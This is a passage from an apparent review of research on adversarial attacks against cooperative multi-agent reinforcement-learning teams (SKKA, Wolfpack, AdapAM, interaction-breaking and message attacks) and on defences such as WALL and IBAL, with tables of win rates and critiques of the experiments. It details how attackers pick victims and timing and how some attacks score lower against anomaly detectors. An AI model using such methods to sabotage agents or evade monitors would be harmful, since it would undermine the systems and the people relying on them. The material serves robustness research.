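|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 3 at step 1 | 1 | Agent 3 at step 2 | 8 |
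| 2 | Agent 3 and one other at step 1 | 1 | Agents 1 and 2 at step 1 | 10 |
| 3 | Everyone at step 1 | 11 | Everyone at step 1 | 11 |

With one compromised agent, the method picks the wrong time window. With two, it picks the right window, but its ranking of agents misses the right pair because each of the two can cover for the other. Teams of identical Marines may well contain such pairs.

For small teams, the attacker could avoid both errors with little computation. Trying each of the ten pairs on 2s3z with each start takes about 10 × 45 × 45 = 20,250 predictions, roughly nine times as many as the current search. On 25m, trying all 53,130 sets of five Marines this way would take about 54 million predictions, so the attacker needs some shortcut.

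Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, train a model to rank the agents. They point out that an agent's actions may matter only in combination with other agents' actions, or only some steps later. Their method gives each member of a trained team a masking agent, which decides at every step whether to replace that member's action with a random one. The masking agents learn together to replace as many actions as they can while keeping the team's reward close to normal. The members whose actions they rarely replace are the important ones, and the ranking can change from step to step. The method needs only the agents' observations and actions, not their networks. In seven tasks, attacks guided by these rankings did 14 to 289% better than attacks guided by other explanation methods.

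Learning the masks together does not fully solve the problem of substitutes. Chen and colleagues combine the masking agents' values with non-negative weights, as QMIX does. This kind of combination cannot exactly represent step 1 of the game above, where masking Agent 1 is harmless only if Agent 2 still acts.

The window must also be unbroken. If a battle has two critical moments 15 steps apart, SKKA must either attack only one of them or also attack every step in between. Because every attacked agent takes its lowest-Q action, SKKA still has the weakness that Hu and Zhang's second small game exposed.

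### A predictor that has seen only normal play

The predictor's results were close to the real ones in unattacked games. When Yang and colleagues ran 100 battles on 2s3z with the predictor in place of the game, the team won 92%, compared with 97.8% in the real game. In the navigation task, the average distance score was 0.687 with the predictor and 0.660 without it. But an attack pushes the team into situations that are rare in normal play and in the 10,000 training games.

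Pham and colleagues guarded against this by also recording agents that acted at random. They also found that model accuracy mattered little for c-MBA. On the four-legged robot, a model with more than twice the prediction error of their best one made the attack about as strong. However, c-MBA predicts one step ahead, while SKKA feeds its predictions back in for a whole battle, so errors can accumulate. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks*, reward predictions became inaccurate over more steps, which is partly why its attack uses a hand-made score and a short horizon.

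SKKA only needs its predictions to put the starting steps in roughly the right order, and the fall in win rates suggests that they do on these maps. The maps make this easier because SMAC battles always begin from the same positions and vary little, so a fixed window can work. On 2s3z, Yang and colleagues searched once, found step 12 and used it in 100 battles. In the *SMACv2* experiments, agents that saw only the time step and their own agent number did as well on 2s3z as agents with full observations, when both trained with MAPPO. SMACv2 draws new starting positions and unit types for every battle, so an attacker there would have to search again each time, with a predictor that covers all of those situations.

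SKKA also requires a lot of access. The attacker must read every agent's network to play out the battle, even if it ends up controlling only one agent, and it needs the full starting state and direct control of its victims' actions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the white-box assumption and leave black-box versions, sensor noise and communication delays to later work. An attack with a low F could still be noticed, because a monitor that compared each agent's action with its Q-values would detect several agents choosing their lowest-rated actions for several steps in a row.

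## Attacking one agent and then its helpers, and training teams to withstand it

SKKA chooses its victims before the battle and attacks the same ones throughout its window. The Wolfpack attack instead hits a single agent for one step, then attacks the teammates most likely to help that agent over the next few steps. Lee, Hwang and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to train sturdier teams, so they tested both the attack and a defence, and their experiments help to show how fragile a team remains after facing an attacker in training.

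### How the attack uses its budget

The attacker may interfere at no more than K steps per battle. A counter k starts at K and falls by one at every step where the executed actions differ from the ones the team chose. At zero, the attacks stop. A single Wolfpack attack runs as follows:

1. At the starting step, the attacker picks one agent at random and replaces its action.
2. The attacker selects m of the other agents as helpers.
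3. For the next t_WP steps, the attacker replaces the actions of all m helpers and leaves the initial victim alone.

If the attacker does this K_WP times in a battle, the total is K = K_WP × (t_WP + 1) attacked steps. For each victim i, the forced action is the one that minimises

Q_tot(s, a_i, a_−i),

where a_−i are the actions that the other agents chose. In a QMIX team, this is always the victim's own lowest-Q action. The Wolfpack attack thus forces the same wrong actions as SKKA does in StarCraft, and differs in whom it attacks and when.

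The counter ignores how many agents the attacker alters at a step. One Wolfpack attack alters 1 + m × t_WP agent-steps, so on 8m, with m = 3 and t_WP = 3, it uses 4 units of the budget but alters 10 agent-steps. Lee, Hwang and colleagues limited m to about half of the victim's teammates, rounded down. (They print the limit as m < ⌊(n−1)/2⌋ for a team of n agents, but this would rule out every value of m that they used, so they presumably meant ≤.)

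### Which agents count as helpers

The attacker doesn't wait to see which teammates react. It works out who would react from the team's networks at the starting step. First, it computes how much the forced action lowers the team value:

ΔQ_tot = Q_tot(s, a) − Q_tot(s, ã),

where a are the intended actions and ã are the same actions with the victim's replaced. It then works out what one small training update would do to each teammate's Q-values if the update tried to make up for this drop:

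Q̃_j = Q_j − α ∂ΔQ_tot/∂Q_j,

where α is a learning rate. The attacker converts Q_j and Q̃_j into action probabilities with the softmax and measures the distance between them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The m teammates with the largest divergence become the helpers.

A rough calculation shows which agents score highly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues say that the update raises the teammates' Q-values. Suppose that it raises only the Q-value of the action that agent j was about to take, and raises it by αw_j, where w_j = ∂Q_tot/∂Q_j is the agent's weight in the team value. For a small update, the divergence is then about

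½ (αw_j)² p_j (1 − p_j),

where p_j is the softmax probability of that action. The score is high for agents with a large weight in the team value and with p_j near one half, meaning no strong preference for the action. In a VDN team, which simply adds up the Q-values, every weight equals 1. On this reading, the attacker would choose much the same helpers whichever agent it hit first. In a QMIX team, the weights depend on the state and can shift when the victim's Q-value falls, so the choice can reflect who was hit, but only indirectly.

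One example, from the MMM map, suggests that the choice can still make tactical sense. Each side on this map has seven Marines, two Marauders and one Medivac, a unit that heals the others. The attacker forced Agent 8 to walk towards the enemy instead of shooting. A simpler rule, which picks the agents whose observations are most similar to the victim's, chose Agents 3, 4, 7 and 9. That left Agent 10 free to heal the victim and Agent 2 to guard it. The proposed rule chose Agents 2 and 10, along with two agents that were shooting at the victim's attackers, and the victim died.

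### When the attack begins

To choose a starting step, the attacker estimates the total drop in team value over all the steps of a Wolfpack attack:

D_t = Σ ΔQ_tot at step l, for l from t to t + t_WP.

If Q_tot were exact, each drop would be the reward that the team loses through that one change if it plays its best afterwards. Without discounting of later rewards, the drops along the attacked path would then add up to the whole loss. In the first of Hu and Zhang's small games, the drops at points B and C together make up the fall from 50 to −100. An attacker that adds up the drops can therefore detect that a nearly harmless change leads to a large loss later, as long as both changes fall within one attack. However, Q_tot is only an estimate, and a poor one once a team member misbehaves.

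Trying an attack at every step in the real game would be slow. The attacker instead trains a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, on stored battles to predict the states and observations that follow an attack. It then computes D for an attack that starts now and for one that starts at each of the next 19 steps. The chance of starting now is

exp(D_0/T) / Σ_j exp(D_j/T), for j from 0 to 19,

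where D_j is the estimated drop for an attack that starts j steps from now and T is a temperature that controls how strongly the attacker favours the best step. If all 20 drops are equal, the chance is 5%. If the drop from attacking now is one point larger than each of the others, the chance is 28% at T = 0.5, the setting that Lee, Hwang and colleagues used. It would be almost 100% at T = 0.1 and 5.5% at T = 10.

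This rule compares the present with the near future but, unlike the exact recursion for small games, ignores how much of the budget is left. It also makes the timing partly random, which hurts an attacker trying to win one battle but helps in training, because a very low T concentrates the attacks on a few steps and leaves the trained team weak at the others.

### Earlier attackers that evolve

Methods for training against an adversary are older than the Wolfpack attack. Lee, Hwang and colleagues trace these methods back to RARL (2017), in which an agent and a single adversary learn against each other. A team trained this way may learn to beat only that adversary, so RAP (2020) draws the adversary at random from a population.

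ROMANCE, which Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, extended this idea to cooperative teams and introduced the limited budget that the Wolfpack attack uses. Each attacker learns which agent to hit and when, and then forces the victim's lowest-Q action. Yuan and colleagues showed that once the attacker is fixed, the attacked game is just another Dec-POMDP, so a team can learn in it with the usual methods. They trained a population of n_p attackers to minimise

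(1/n_p) Σ_j L_opt(φ_j) − α L_div(φ),

where φ_j are the parameters of attacker j. The first term is low when the attackers reduce the team's reward, and L_div is high when they behave differently from one another. (This α sets the weight on diversity and is not a learning rate.) An archive keeps the attackers that are strong and distinct, and new ones replace those that are weak or redundant. The name for this procedure is evolutionary generation of attackers, or EGA.

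In tests of a finished team, EGA draws one attacker at random from the archive. The results therefore describe a typical attacker, and the strongest one may do more damage.

### Damage to unprepared teams

Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained QMIX teams on six maps with five random seeds each and measured their win rates over 100 simulated battles. A random attacker, EGA and the Wolfpack attack each attacked the same number of steps. The attackers came from separate training runs, so no team had faced its attacker before. The table lists the maximum number of agent-steps that the Wolfpack attack can alter.

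| Map | Attacked steps | Wolfpack agent-steps | Wins, no attack | Wins, random | Wins, EGA | Wins, Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 4 | 4 | 99% | 70% | 67% | 31% |
| 3s_vs_3z | 8 | 8 | 99% | 91% | 72% | 84% |
| 2s3z | 8 | 14 | 98% | 80% | 54% | 40% |
| 8m | 4 | 10 | 98% | 69% | 71% | 11% |
| 1c3s5z | 8 | 26 | 99% | 95% | 83% | 59% |
| MMM | 8 | 26 | 99% | 66% | 71% | 10% |

The budgets come from the settings printed with the results. A separate list in the same paper gives 8 attacked steps on 3m and 4 on 3s_vs_3z, so the budgets for those two maps may be swapped.

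The Wolfpack attack's large lead on 8m and MMM comes partly from a larger budget. EGA alters one agent at a time, so on MMM it can change at most 8 actions, while the Wolfpack attack can change 26. The comparison is fairer on the two maps with three agents, where the Wolfpack attack targets only one helper and also alters one agent at a time. It did much more damage than EGA on 3m but less on 3s_vs_3z. The experiments also covered VDN and QPLEX, a method whose mixing weights can depend on the agents' joint action. Across the three training methods, the Wolfpack attack beat EGA in five of the six comparisons on these two maps, twice by about 35 points and three times by less than 10. Moving from a victim to its helper seems useful in some battles even without a larger budget, but not reliably.

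The Wolfpack attack is inefficient compared with an attacker that learns to defeat one particular team. On 1c3s5z, Hu and Zhang's attacker beat a QMIX team almost every time by changing four of the Colossus's actions, whereas a QMIX team won 59% of battles against a Wolfpack attack on up to 26 agent-steps. On 8m, Hu and Zhang's attacker cut the win rate below 1% with 5 to 7 changes, while the Wolfpack attack cut it to 11% with 10. The teams came from different training runs, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. The Wolfpack attack picks its first victim at random, so on 1c3s5z it starts with the Colossus in only one of nine attacks on average. It also forces lowest-Q actions, while Hu and Zhang's attacker learned which actions to force.

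### Separating the helpers from the timing

Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested four altered versions of the attack on 8m and MMM, and used each one both to attack an ordinary QMIX team and to train a new team. They report the results in charts and describe only their direction:

- Choosing the agents with the most similar observations, instead of the proposed helpers, made the attack weaker.
- Starting at random steps, with the same total number of attacks, also made it weaker.
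- Choosing both the helpers and the steps at random made the attack less damaging than the full method.
- Choosing the first victim to minimise Q_tot, instead of at random, made the attack slightly stronger in some cases, such as MMM, but generally produced less robust teams in training.

So the choice of helpers and the choice of step each contribute something. However, no version kept the planned starting step and chose the helpers at random, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from finding the right helpers and how much from stopping any three or four agents for three steps in a row. The VDN results suggest that stopping several agents accounts for much of it. If the calculation above is right, the attacker has no information about who would help a particular victim on a VDN team. Yet the attack cut the average VDN win rate from 96% to 44%, nearly as much as it cut the QMIX team's,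 from 99% to 39%.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, describes a different problem with attacks of this kind. In its replays, forcing the actions with the lowest team value often made units move back and forth, which does less harm than making them retreat until they are out of the fight. Lee, Kang and colleagues attribute the back-and-forth movement to QMIX's mixing restriction, which can make its value estimates unreliable for any action other than the best one.

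### Practising against the Wolfpack attack

The defence, WALL (Wolfpack-Adversarial Learning for MARL, or multi-agent reinforcement learning), takes a QMIX team that has already trained for a million steps and continues ordinary QMIX training in battles that contain Wolfpack attacks. For comparison, Lee, Hwang and colleagues gave teams the same amount of further training against random attacks, RARL, RAP or EGA. They also tested ERNIE, which penalises an agent for changing its behaviour sharply when its observations change slightly.

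Averaged over the six maps, a QMIX team without such training won 39% of battles under the Wolfpack attack, and a WALL team won 93%. WALL teams also did best against EGA, winning 94% of battles, compared with 88% for ROMANCE teams, which had trained against EGA. Against the Wolfpack attack, ROMANCE teams won only 59%, slightly less than the 64% for teams that had trained against random attacks. Training against random attacks therefore gave nearly half of WALL's improvement.

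In replays of WALL teams on 8m, the remaining Marines spread into a wider line, which scatters the enemy's fire, and healthy ones move forward to shield the first victim. On MMM, agents that are not under attack step in front of the victim and shoot at the enemies targeting it.

WALL training did not visibly reduce performance in battles without an attack. WALL teams won 99.4% of them and ordinary QMIX teams 98.7%, though these maps leave little room for a difference because QMIX already wins nearly always. Some other defences did reduce performance. RARL teams won only 84% of unattacked battles on 1c3s5z, with very large differences between training runs, and ROMANCE teams averaged 97%.

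Training against a stronger attacker improves robustness only up to a point. On 8m, teams trained with two Wolfpack attacks per battle, each targeting three helpers, were the most robust. With more attacks or four helpers, learning deteriorated because too few agents were still working for the team to learn a defence.

### Hiding teammates from one another

Lee, Kang and colleagues argue that all these attacks aim at the team value and overlook a more basic weakness, the agents' dependence on one another. Their framework, IBAL (interaction-breaking adversarial learning), divides the team into two groups, G1 and G2, and measures how much the actions of G2 affect G1. The measure is mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Given the history τ, it splits into two parts:

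I(o_G1, a_G1 ; a_G2 | τ) = I(o_G1 ; a_G2 | a_G1, τ) + I(a_G1 ; a_G2 | τ).

Here a_G1 and a_G2 are the groups' current actions and o_G1 is what G1 observes at the next step. The first term on the right is large when G2's actions change what G1 sees. The second is large when the two groups coordinate, so that one group's actions can be predicted from the other's. The attack tries to reduce each term separately:

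- To reduce the first, the attacker sets to zero the numbers in each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group's actions. On 8m, these were the numbers that describe the other group's Marines, so in effect the attack makes the two groups invisible to each other.
- To reduce the second, the attacker makes the agents in G1 take the actions that reveal least about what G2 is doing. It finds them with a network that predicts G2's actions, by choosing the actions of G1 that change the prediction least. In the replays on 8m and MMM, this meant retreating.

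During training, the method draws new groups at random for every battle, with at most K agents in G1. (Here K is a number of agents, not the step budget above.) The masking applies at every step, and the attacker replaces G1's actions with probability P at each step. P is at least 1/K, and its upper limit rises by a tenth whenever the team wins at least 80% of the time.

This attack affects agents throughout the battle, so it is not sparse, and its damage is weak evidence of how few steps an attacker needs. On 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, K is 1, so P is 1 and the attacker controls one agent at every step. On 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM, K is 4 and the tests use P = 0.25, but the agents still lose sight of the other group throughout the battle. The attack is useful here as a harder test for teams trained against limited budgets.

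### Four teams under the same attacks

Lee, Kang and colleagues trained all their teams for ten million steps and tested them on the six maps used for the Wolfpack attack. The table shows win rates averaged over those maps. The last column gives the win rates when one randomly chosen unit was missing from the start and there was no other attack.

| Team | No attack | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit missing |
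|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 97% | 68% | 40% | 6% | 25% |
| ROMANCE | 98% | 89% | 64% | 14% | 40% |
| WALL | 98% | 92% | 92% | 14% | 38% |
| IBAL | 99% | 93% | 86% | 86% | 80% |

Each of the three defences made a large difference against the attack it trained on. WALL remained the best defence against the Wolfpack attack, but on 3m it won no battles under the interaction-breaking attack, the same as undefended QMIX. IBAL did better against attacks it had not trained on, although the comparison favours it. It trained against the hardest attack in the table, which alters both observations and actions, so the lighter attacks may have contained little that was new to it. Many of the published win rates are close to multiples of 1/96, which would fit samples of 96 battles. A gap of a few percentage points in a single test could therefore be luck, but the gaps in the last two columns are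 far too large for that.

No method reduced performance in unattacked battles. SMACv2 leaves more room for differences because ordinary QMIX wins less often there. IBAL teams won 78%, 52% and 77% of unattacked battles on three SMACv2 maps, compared with 61%, 45% and 55% for QMIX, possibly because random groupings force the team to practise many kinds of cooperation, which also helps when every battle starts differently. Lee, Kang and colleagues did not test WALL or ROMANCE on SMACv2, so the gain may not extend to training against sparse attacks.

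The missing-unit test also changes how to read the 2020 attack on a Stalker, which seemed to work mainly by removing a useful fighter. On the same map, 2s3z, QMIX teams in the 2026 tests won none of their battles with one unit missing, but IBAL teams won 82%. On 8m, seven IBAL Marines beat eight enemies 87% of the time. Losing one unit on these maps therefore matters much less than the attacks on ordinary QMIX teams suggest, and a good part of the weakness comes from how those teams learned to play. On 3m, however, where two Marines have to face three, IBAL won only 25%. With two units missing, no method could cope on the four smallest maps, but IBAL won 71% on 1c3s5z and 58% on MMM, compared with 50% and 27% for WALL.

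### Whether the defences hold beyond their training budget

In the main comparisons, teams tested against the kind of attack they had trained on never faced a larger budget than in training. The WALL teams trained with 8 to 16 attacked steps per battle and faced 4 to 8 in the tests.

| Map | Attacked steps in WALL's training | Attacked steps in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 8 | 4 or 8 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 16 | 8 or 4 |
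| 2s3z | 12 | 8 |
| 8m | 8 | 4 |
| 1c3s5z | 16 | 8 |
| MMM | 16 | 8 |

The double entries are there because the two lists of settings disagree. The test budget could have matched the training budget only on 3m. ROMANCE and the other rival methods kept their original settings, so some of them may have been trained with a smaller budget than WALL was. If so, part of WALL's lead over those methods in the Wolfpack tests comes from having trained with more interference.

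In some extra tests on 8m and MMM, Lee, Hwang and colleagues attacked teams on more steps than in training. They trained WALL teams against weaker versions of the Wolfpack attack and then tested them against the default one. On MMM, a team trained with one Wolfpack attack per battle faced 4 attacked steps in training and at least 8 in testing. Teams trained with too few attacks, or with attacks that were too short, were less robust. The results appear only in charts, without numbers for how far the win rates fell.

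IBAL's tests replace actions with a fixed probability of 1/K. This is the lowest probability allowed during training, when it could rise to 1.

The missing-unit test goes further beyond the training budget, at least for WALL and ROMANCE. A unit missing from the start resembles an agent the attacker controls at every step, although a compromised unit can still draw enemy fire. On 8m, WALL trained with at most 8 attacked steps per battle and won 84 to 86% of its battles under the Wolfpack attack across two sets of experiments. With one Marine missing, it won 25%, compared with 13% for ordinary QMIX. Training against short disruptions therefore gave limited protection against a long one. A direct test would attack a trained WALL team for 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps to find where its win rate starts to fall, but the published results don't include one.

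### Whether attacks on finished teams overstate their fragility

In the 2022 workshop paper *Model and Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that most of this research may exaggerate what an attacker can do, because it attacks finished teams that never learned to expect an attack. They propose attacking during training instead, by altering the actions that agents sample while they explore, so that the learning team can observe the results and adapt. A tight limit keeps the changes small enough that the other agents cannot tell them from ordinary exploration.

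The results of WALL and IBAL support much of the objection. Under the same Wolfpack attack, ordinary QMIX teams won about 40% of battles and WALL teams won more than 90%. IBAL raised the win rate under its own attack from 6% to 86%. A very low win rate for an ordinary QMIX team therefore shows what happens to a team trained without regard to attackers, not that cooperative teams in general must collapse after a handful of changed actions. It is still the right figure for anyone who deploys such a team.

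These teams had met errors in training, though. QMIX agents explore by taking random actions, and in the 2025 experiments each agent still did so at 5% of steps late in training. In a battle of 27 steps on 8m, eight agents take about 8 × 27 × 0.05 ≈ 11 random actions. The team thus learned to win despite more altered actions per battle than Hu and Zhang needed on that map, but it had not practised against errors that fall on one agent at critical moments. This gap is why a sparse attack can work, and it also explains how an attack in training could hide among random actions.

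The objection is only partly reassuring, because Wu and colleagues report that their attacks significantly undermined several learning methods by disturbing the balance between exploring new actions and using known good ones. Teams that can adapt to an attacker are therefore not safe from it. But Wu and colleagues' attacker needs access to the team's training process, whereas Hu and Zhang's needs such access only in its own copy of the simulator. Wu and colleagues' attacker also damages what the team learns rather than its performance in a particular battle.

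The defences were also tested against weaker attackers than they might face in practice. Lee, Hwang and colleagues used attackers from independent training runs, and neither they nor Lee, Kang and colleagues trained a new attacker, step by step, to defeat a finished WALL or IBAL team. Hu and Zhang's method trains such an attacker against an ordinary team. Running it against the defended teams would show whether training has raised the number of agent-steps needed to defeat them or has only removed the weaknesses that the Wolfpack and interaction-breaking attacks exploit. Until someone does this, the high win rates of WALL and IBAL are evidence only about familiar attacks at familiar budgets. WALL's win rate fell from 92% to 14% under an unfamiliar attack, which is a reason to expect that an adaptive attacker would do better.

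## Changing the attacked agent at every step

AdapAM, the learned attack that did more damage than AMCA on 8m and bane_vs_bane, can pick a new victim at every step, as RTCA does, but it learns how to choose instead of searching afresh each time. It trains on the team it is going to attack, unlike the attackers in the tests of WALL and IBAL. Some of the teams it attacked had been hardened with ROMANCE. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who also devised the masking agents for ranking a team's members, describe it in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (AAAI conference proceedings, March 2026).

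### Choosing an agent and then an action

At each step, the attacker reads the state s of the whole environment, then chooses a victim and a harmful action for it. One network gives each agent i a probability C₁(i | s), and the attacker draws the victim from these probabilities. A second network takes the state and the victim's identity and gives each possible harmful action ã a probability C₂(ã | s, i). Splitting the decision keeps the networks small. On 8m, eight agents with 13 useful actions each make 104 agent-action pairs, but the two networks need only 8 + 13 = 21 outputs.

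The attacker's reward is the team's reward with its sign reversed:

r^a = −R(s, a, s′).

Chen and colleagues train the attacker with soft actor-critic, a method that estimates future reward and adds a bonus for keeping the choices varied. The estimated value of forcing action ã on agent i moves towards

r^a + γ [ Q(s′, i′, ã′) − α log π(i′, ã′ | s′) ],

where i′ and ã′ are the attacker's own choices at the next step, π is the probability of making them, and α sets the size of the bonus.

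Because i′ and ã′ are in the formula, AdapAM's attacker values each mistake by what happens if the attack continues, whereas RTCA scores a mistake by what happens without further attacks. AdapAM can therefore learn to force a nearly harmless mistake now that allows a very damaging one later, as the best attacker does in Hu and Zhang's small games. Chen and colleagues don't show whether AdapAM found any such combinations in practice.

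AdapAM's reward does not penalize interference, unlike that of Hu and Zhang's attacker, so it provides no incentive to leave a step unattacked. The attack is sparse only because the method allows one victim at a time and the experimenters can limit the number of attacked steps.

### Imitating networks that the attacker cannot read

At test time, AdapAM changes only what the victim observes. Because it cannot read the victim's network to calculate these changes, it trains a proxy network to imitate each agent's network, using recorded observations and actions. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the real agent's choices from the proxy's, while the proxy learns to make choices that the discriminator classifies as real.

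The attacker then looks for a false observation õ close to the true one, o, that minimises

‖o − õ‖ + f(õ), with f(õ) = max{ max_{a≠ã} Z(a) − Z(ã), 0 }.

Z(a) is the proxy's score for action a before conversion to probabilities. The term f falls to zero once the wanted action has the highest score, and the search then only makes the change smaller.

Chen and colleagues write that this technique misleads its target 100% of the time. That is plausible for the proxy, whose gradients the attacker can read. The real agent may react differently, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often it took the intended action. A proxy also can't copy all of a QMIX agent's choices exactly, because it chooses from the current observation alone, while the agent's network retains information from earlier steps.

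The attack is black-box only in the sense that the attacker does not need access to the internals of the agents' networks. It does need the full state of the environment at every step, and to train, it needs the team's reward and many games against the team itself. Under the stated assumptions, the attacker can also control its victims' actions during training, although the published algorithm uses false observations during training as well.

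### Ordinary and hardened teams in eight environments

Chen and colleagues tested AdapAM on four SMAC maps, two navigation tasks, and two Google Research Football scenarios, in which a trained team plays against a built-in one. In each environment, they attacked one team trained with QMIX and one trained with ROMANCE.

The perturbation rate is the percentage of an episode's time steps at which the attack runs. It does not measure the size of the changes. When the attacker alters one of n agents at a time, F is the rate divided by n. A rate of 100% gives F = 0.125 on 8m and 0.037 on 27m_vs_30m, where 27 Marines face 30. Random noise on every agent at every step gives F = 1.

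Each cell in the table gives the ordinary team's win rate, then the hardened team's, at a perturbation rate of 100%. The fixed-agent column shows AMI, an attack that directly controls one agent throughout the episode.

| Environment | No attack | AdapAM | Fixed agent (AMI) | Noise on all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100% / 91% | 0% / 0% | 17% / 19% | 0% / 0% |
| 8m | 100% / 94% | 0% / 0% | 25% / 22% | 6% / 10% |
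| bane_vs_bane | 100% / 90% | 22% / 24% | 36% / 33% | 16% / 21% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94% / 84% | 28% / 29% | 39% / 37% | 23% / 25% |
| Football, counterattack | 100% / 91% | 0% / 0% | 5% / 6% | 0% / 3% |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 16% / 16% | 0% / 10% |

Hardening teams with ROMANCE made almost no difference against AdapAM. Under attack, the hardened teams' win rates were at most two percentage points higher than those of ordinary teams, and without an attack they were 2 to 10 points lower. A likely reason is that AdapAM interfered at every step, far exceeding the limited budget of the attackers in ROMANCE's training.

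Chen and colleagues conclude that AdapAM had the strongest effect on hardened teams in every case, but noise on all agents did more damage on the two largest maps. The difference was only three or four points, and the noise altered 24 or 27 times as many agent-steps as AdapAM did.

In the navigation tasks, all the attacks did similar damage. In the task where agents spread out over landmarks, AdapAM lowered the reward from −547 to −1,059, random noise to −1,057, and the weakest attack to −968. These agents seem to fail under almost any steady disturbance of what they see, so a clever choice of victim would add little.

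The tests also covered attack rates of 50, 40, 30 and 15%, with results only in charts. AdapAM did more damage than the other attacks at almost every rate, except on the two largest maps, where noise on all agents again did more. A rate of 15% on 8m means F = 0.019, which would make AdapAM one of the sparser attacks on that map. The learned policy selects an agent and an action but not when to attack, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how they chose which steps to attack at the lower rates.

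### No test without the adaptive choice

Chen and colleagues do not report a test of AdapAM with a fixed victim and everything else unchanged, which is needed to support the claim that adaptive choice makes the attack strong. The closest evidence is a comparison with two rival attacks on a fixed agent, AMI and the 2020 attack by Lin and colleagues, which alters the agent's observations. AdapAM did more damage than either in all eight environments.

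These attacks differ from AdapAM in how they choose both victims and harmful actions, and the 2020 attack also builds its false observations differently. Hu and Zhang found on 1c3s5z that the identity of the fixed victim matters too, but Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as the default agent. If that agent is of the wrong type, any adaptive attack would look good by comparison.

Chen and colleagues also don't report which agents AdapAM selected or how often it switched. On 1c3s5z, it might have chosen the Colossus at nearly every step until the Colossus died. The result would then be evidence for learning whom to attack, but not for changing victims during a battle. Training the second network separately for each of the nine possible fixed victims and comparing the best resulting attacker with AdapAM would settle the question.

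Other experiments make the gap harder to interpret. On bane_vs_bane, this QMIX team won 36% of its battles when the attacker controlled one fixed agent, but Hu and Zhang's QMIX team won 76 to 82% when a learned attacker controlled one of its agents. On 8m, Hu and Zhang's attack was much stronger. Each study trained its own teams and attackers, and either could explain differences this large.

### What a detector picked up

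Chen and colleagues used two measures of how noticeable the attacks on ordinary teams were. The first was the largest change to any number in an observation, which ranged across the eight environments from 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM, 0.15 to 0.23 for the 2020 attack, and 0.31 to 0.40 for the random noise.

The second was a detector that Kazari, Shereen and Dán published in 2023. It predicts how likely each agent is to take each action and flags actions that look abnormal. Chen and colleagues report its performance as an F1 score,

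F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of alarms that are correct and R is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1.

| Attack | F1, lowest to highest over the eight environments | F1 on 27m_vs_30m |
|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 0.36–0.71 | 0.36 |
| AMCA | 0.57–0.76 | 0.57 |
| Fixed agent, false observations (2020 attack) | 0.61–0.79 | 0.62 |
| Fixed agent, direct control (AMI) | 0.65–0.81 | 0.65 |
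| Noise on all agents | 0.82–0.92 | 0.91 |

AdapAM had the lowest F1 score in every environment. An F1 score reflects both missed attacks and false alarms, so the 0.57 on 1c3s5z could come from a detector that caught every attack but whose alarms were 60% false, or from one that raised no false alarms but missed 60% of the attacks.

The score also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose the detector judges each agent at each step and always raises an alarm. It would score a perfect 1 against noise on every agent, because every case is an attack, but only 0.07 against an attack on one of 27 agents. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they counted agents, steps or whole battles, so part of the gap between AdapAM and the noise may come from how they counted. The two fixed-agent attacks are a fairer comparison because they also alter one agent per step. On 8m, the detector scored 0.69 and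 0.77 against those two and 0.59 against AdapAM.

### Altering the messages that one agent receives

AdapAM learns its choices from thousands of steps of play, but a white-box attacker can calculate them from the agents' networks at each step. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) did this for teams whose members send one another messages, which QMIX teams don't do. The attacker intercepts the messages on their way to one agent and changes some of the numbers in them. RTCA and c-MBA had already studied the choice of victim in attacks on observations, although Standen and colleagues write that nobody had studied it in attacks on cooperative learners.

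To choose, the attacker asks how strongly a tiny change in a message would push the receiving agent towards a mistake. Let m_ij be the message that agent i receives from agent j, and let L be a function that grows as agent i moves closer to a mistake. The score of the message is

P(i, j) = Σ_l |∂L / ∂m_ij,l|,

where l runs over the numbers in the message. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. For each agent, the attacker keeps the highest-scoring incoming messages, up to a number set in advance.
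2. The attacker adds up these scores for each agent and takes the agent with the highest total as the victim.
3. If the victim's total exceeds a threshold φ, the attacker alters those messages. Otherwise it leaves this step alone.
4. It makes the alterations with PGD, in 20 small steps, and the total change can have a length of at most 1.

The same score thus decides which messages, which agent and which steps to attack, and the attacker doesn't need to train anything.

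The result depends on which actions the loss L favours. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 5, 4 and 0. Earlier attacks often used an untargeted loss, which only pushes the agent away from its best action. The agent may then switch to the action worth 4, which lowers the value only slightly. Standen and colleagues propose a maximum loss, which pushes the agent towards the action worth 0, although a small change may not be enough to get it there. Their weighted loss is a compromise that weights each action in proportion to how far its Q-value falls below the best one, which gives weights of 0, 1/6 and 5/6 in this example.

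The loss also affects the choice of victim. When an agent strongly prefers one action, the softmax gives that action a probability close to 1, and the gradient of the untargeted loss shrinks towards zero. The untargeted score is therefore highest for undecided agents, whose mistakes probably matter least. Under the 2017 timing rule of Lin and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker acts when the preference is strong. The gradient of the weighted loss does not vanish for a confident agent, so an attacker using it can still select one.

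### Thirty scenarios

Standen and colleagues used five environments: a navigation game, two versions of a hunt in which three predators chase six prey, and two road networks in which cars must cross junctions without colliding. The small network has at most five cars and the large one at most 20. In each environment, they tested two kinds of communication. Agents either sent their whole observations to one another or used a method called RIAL to learn which of four short messages to send.

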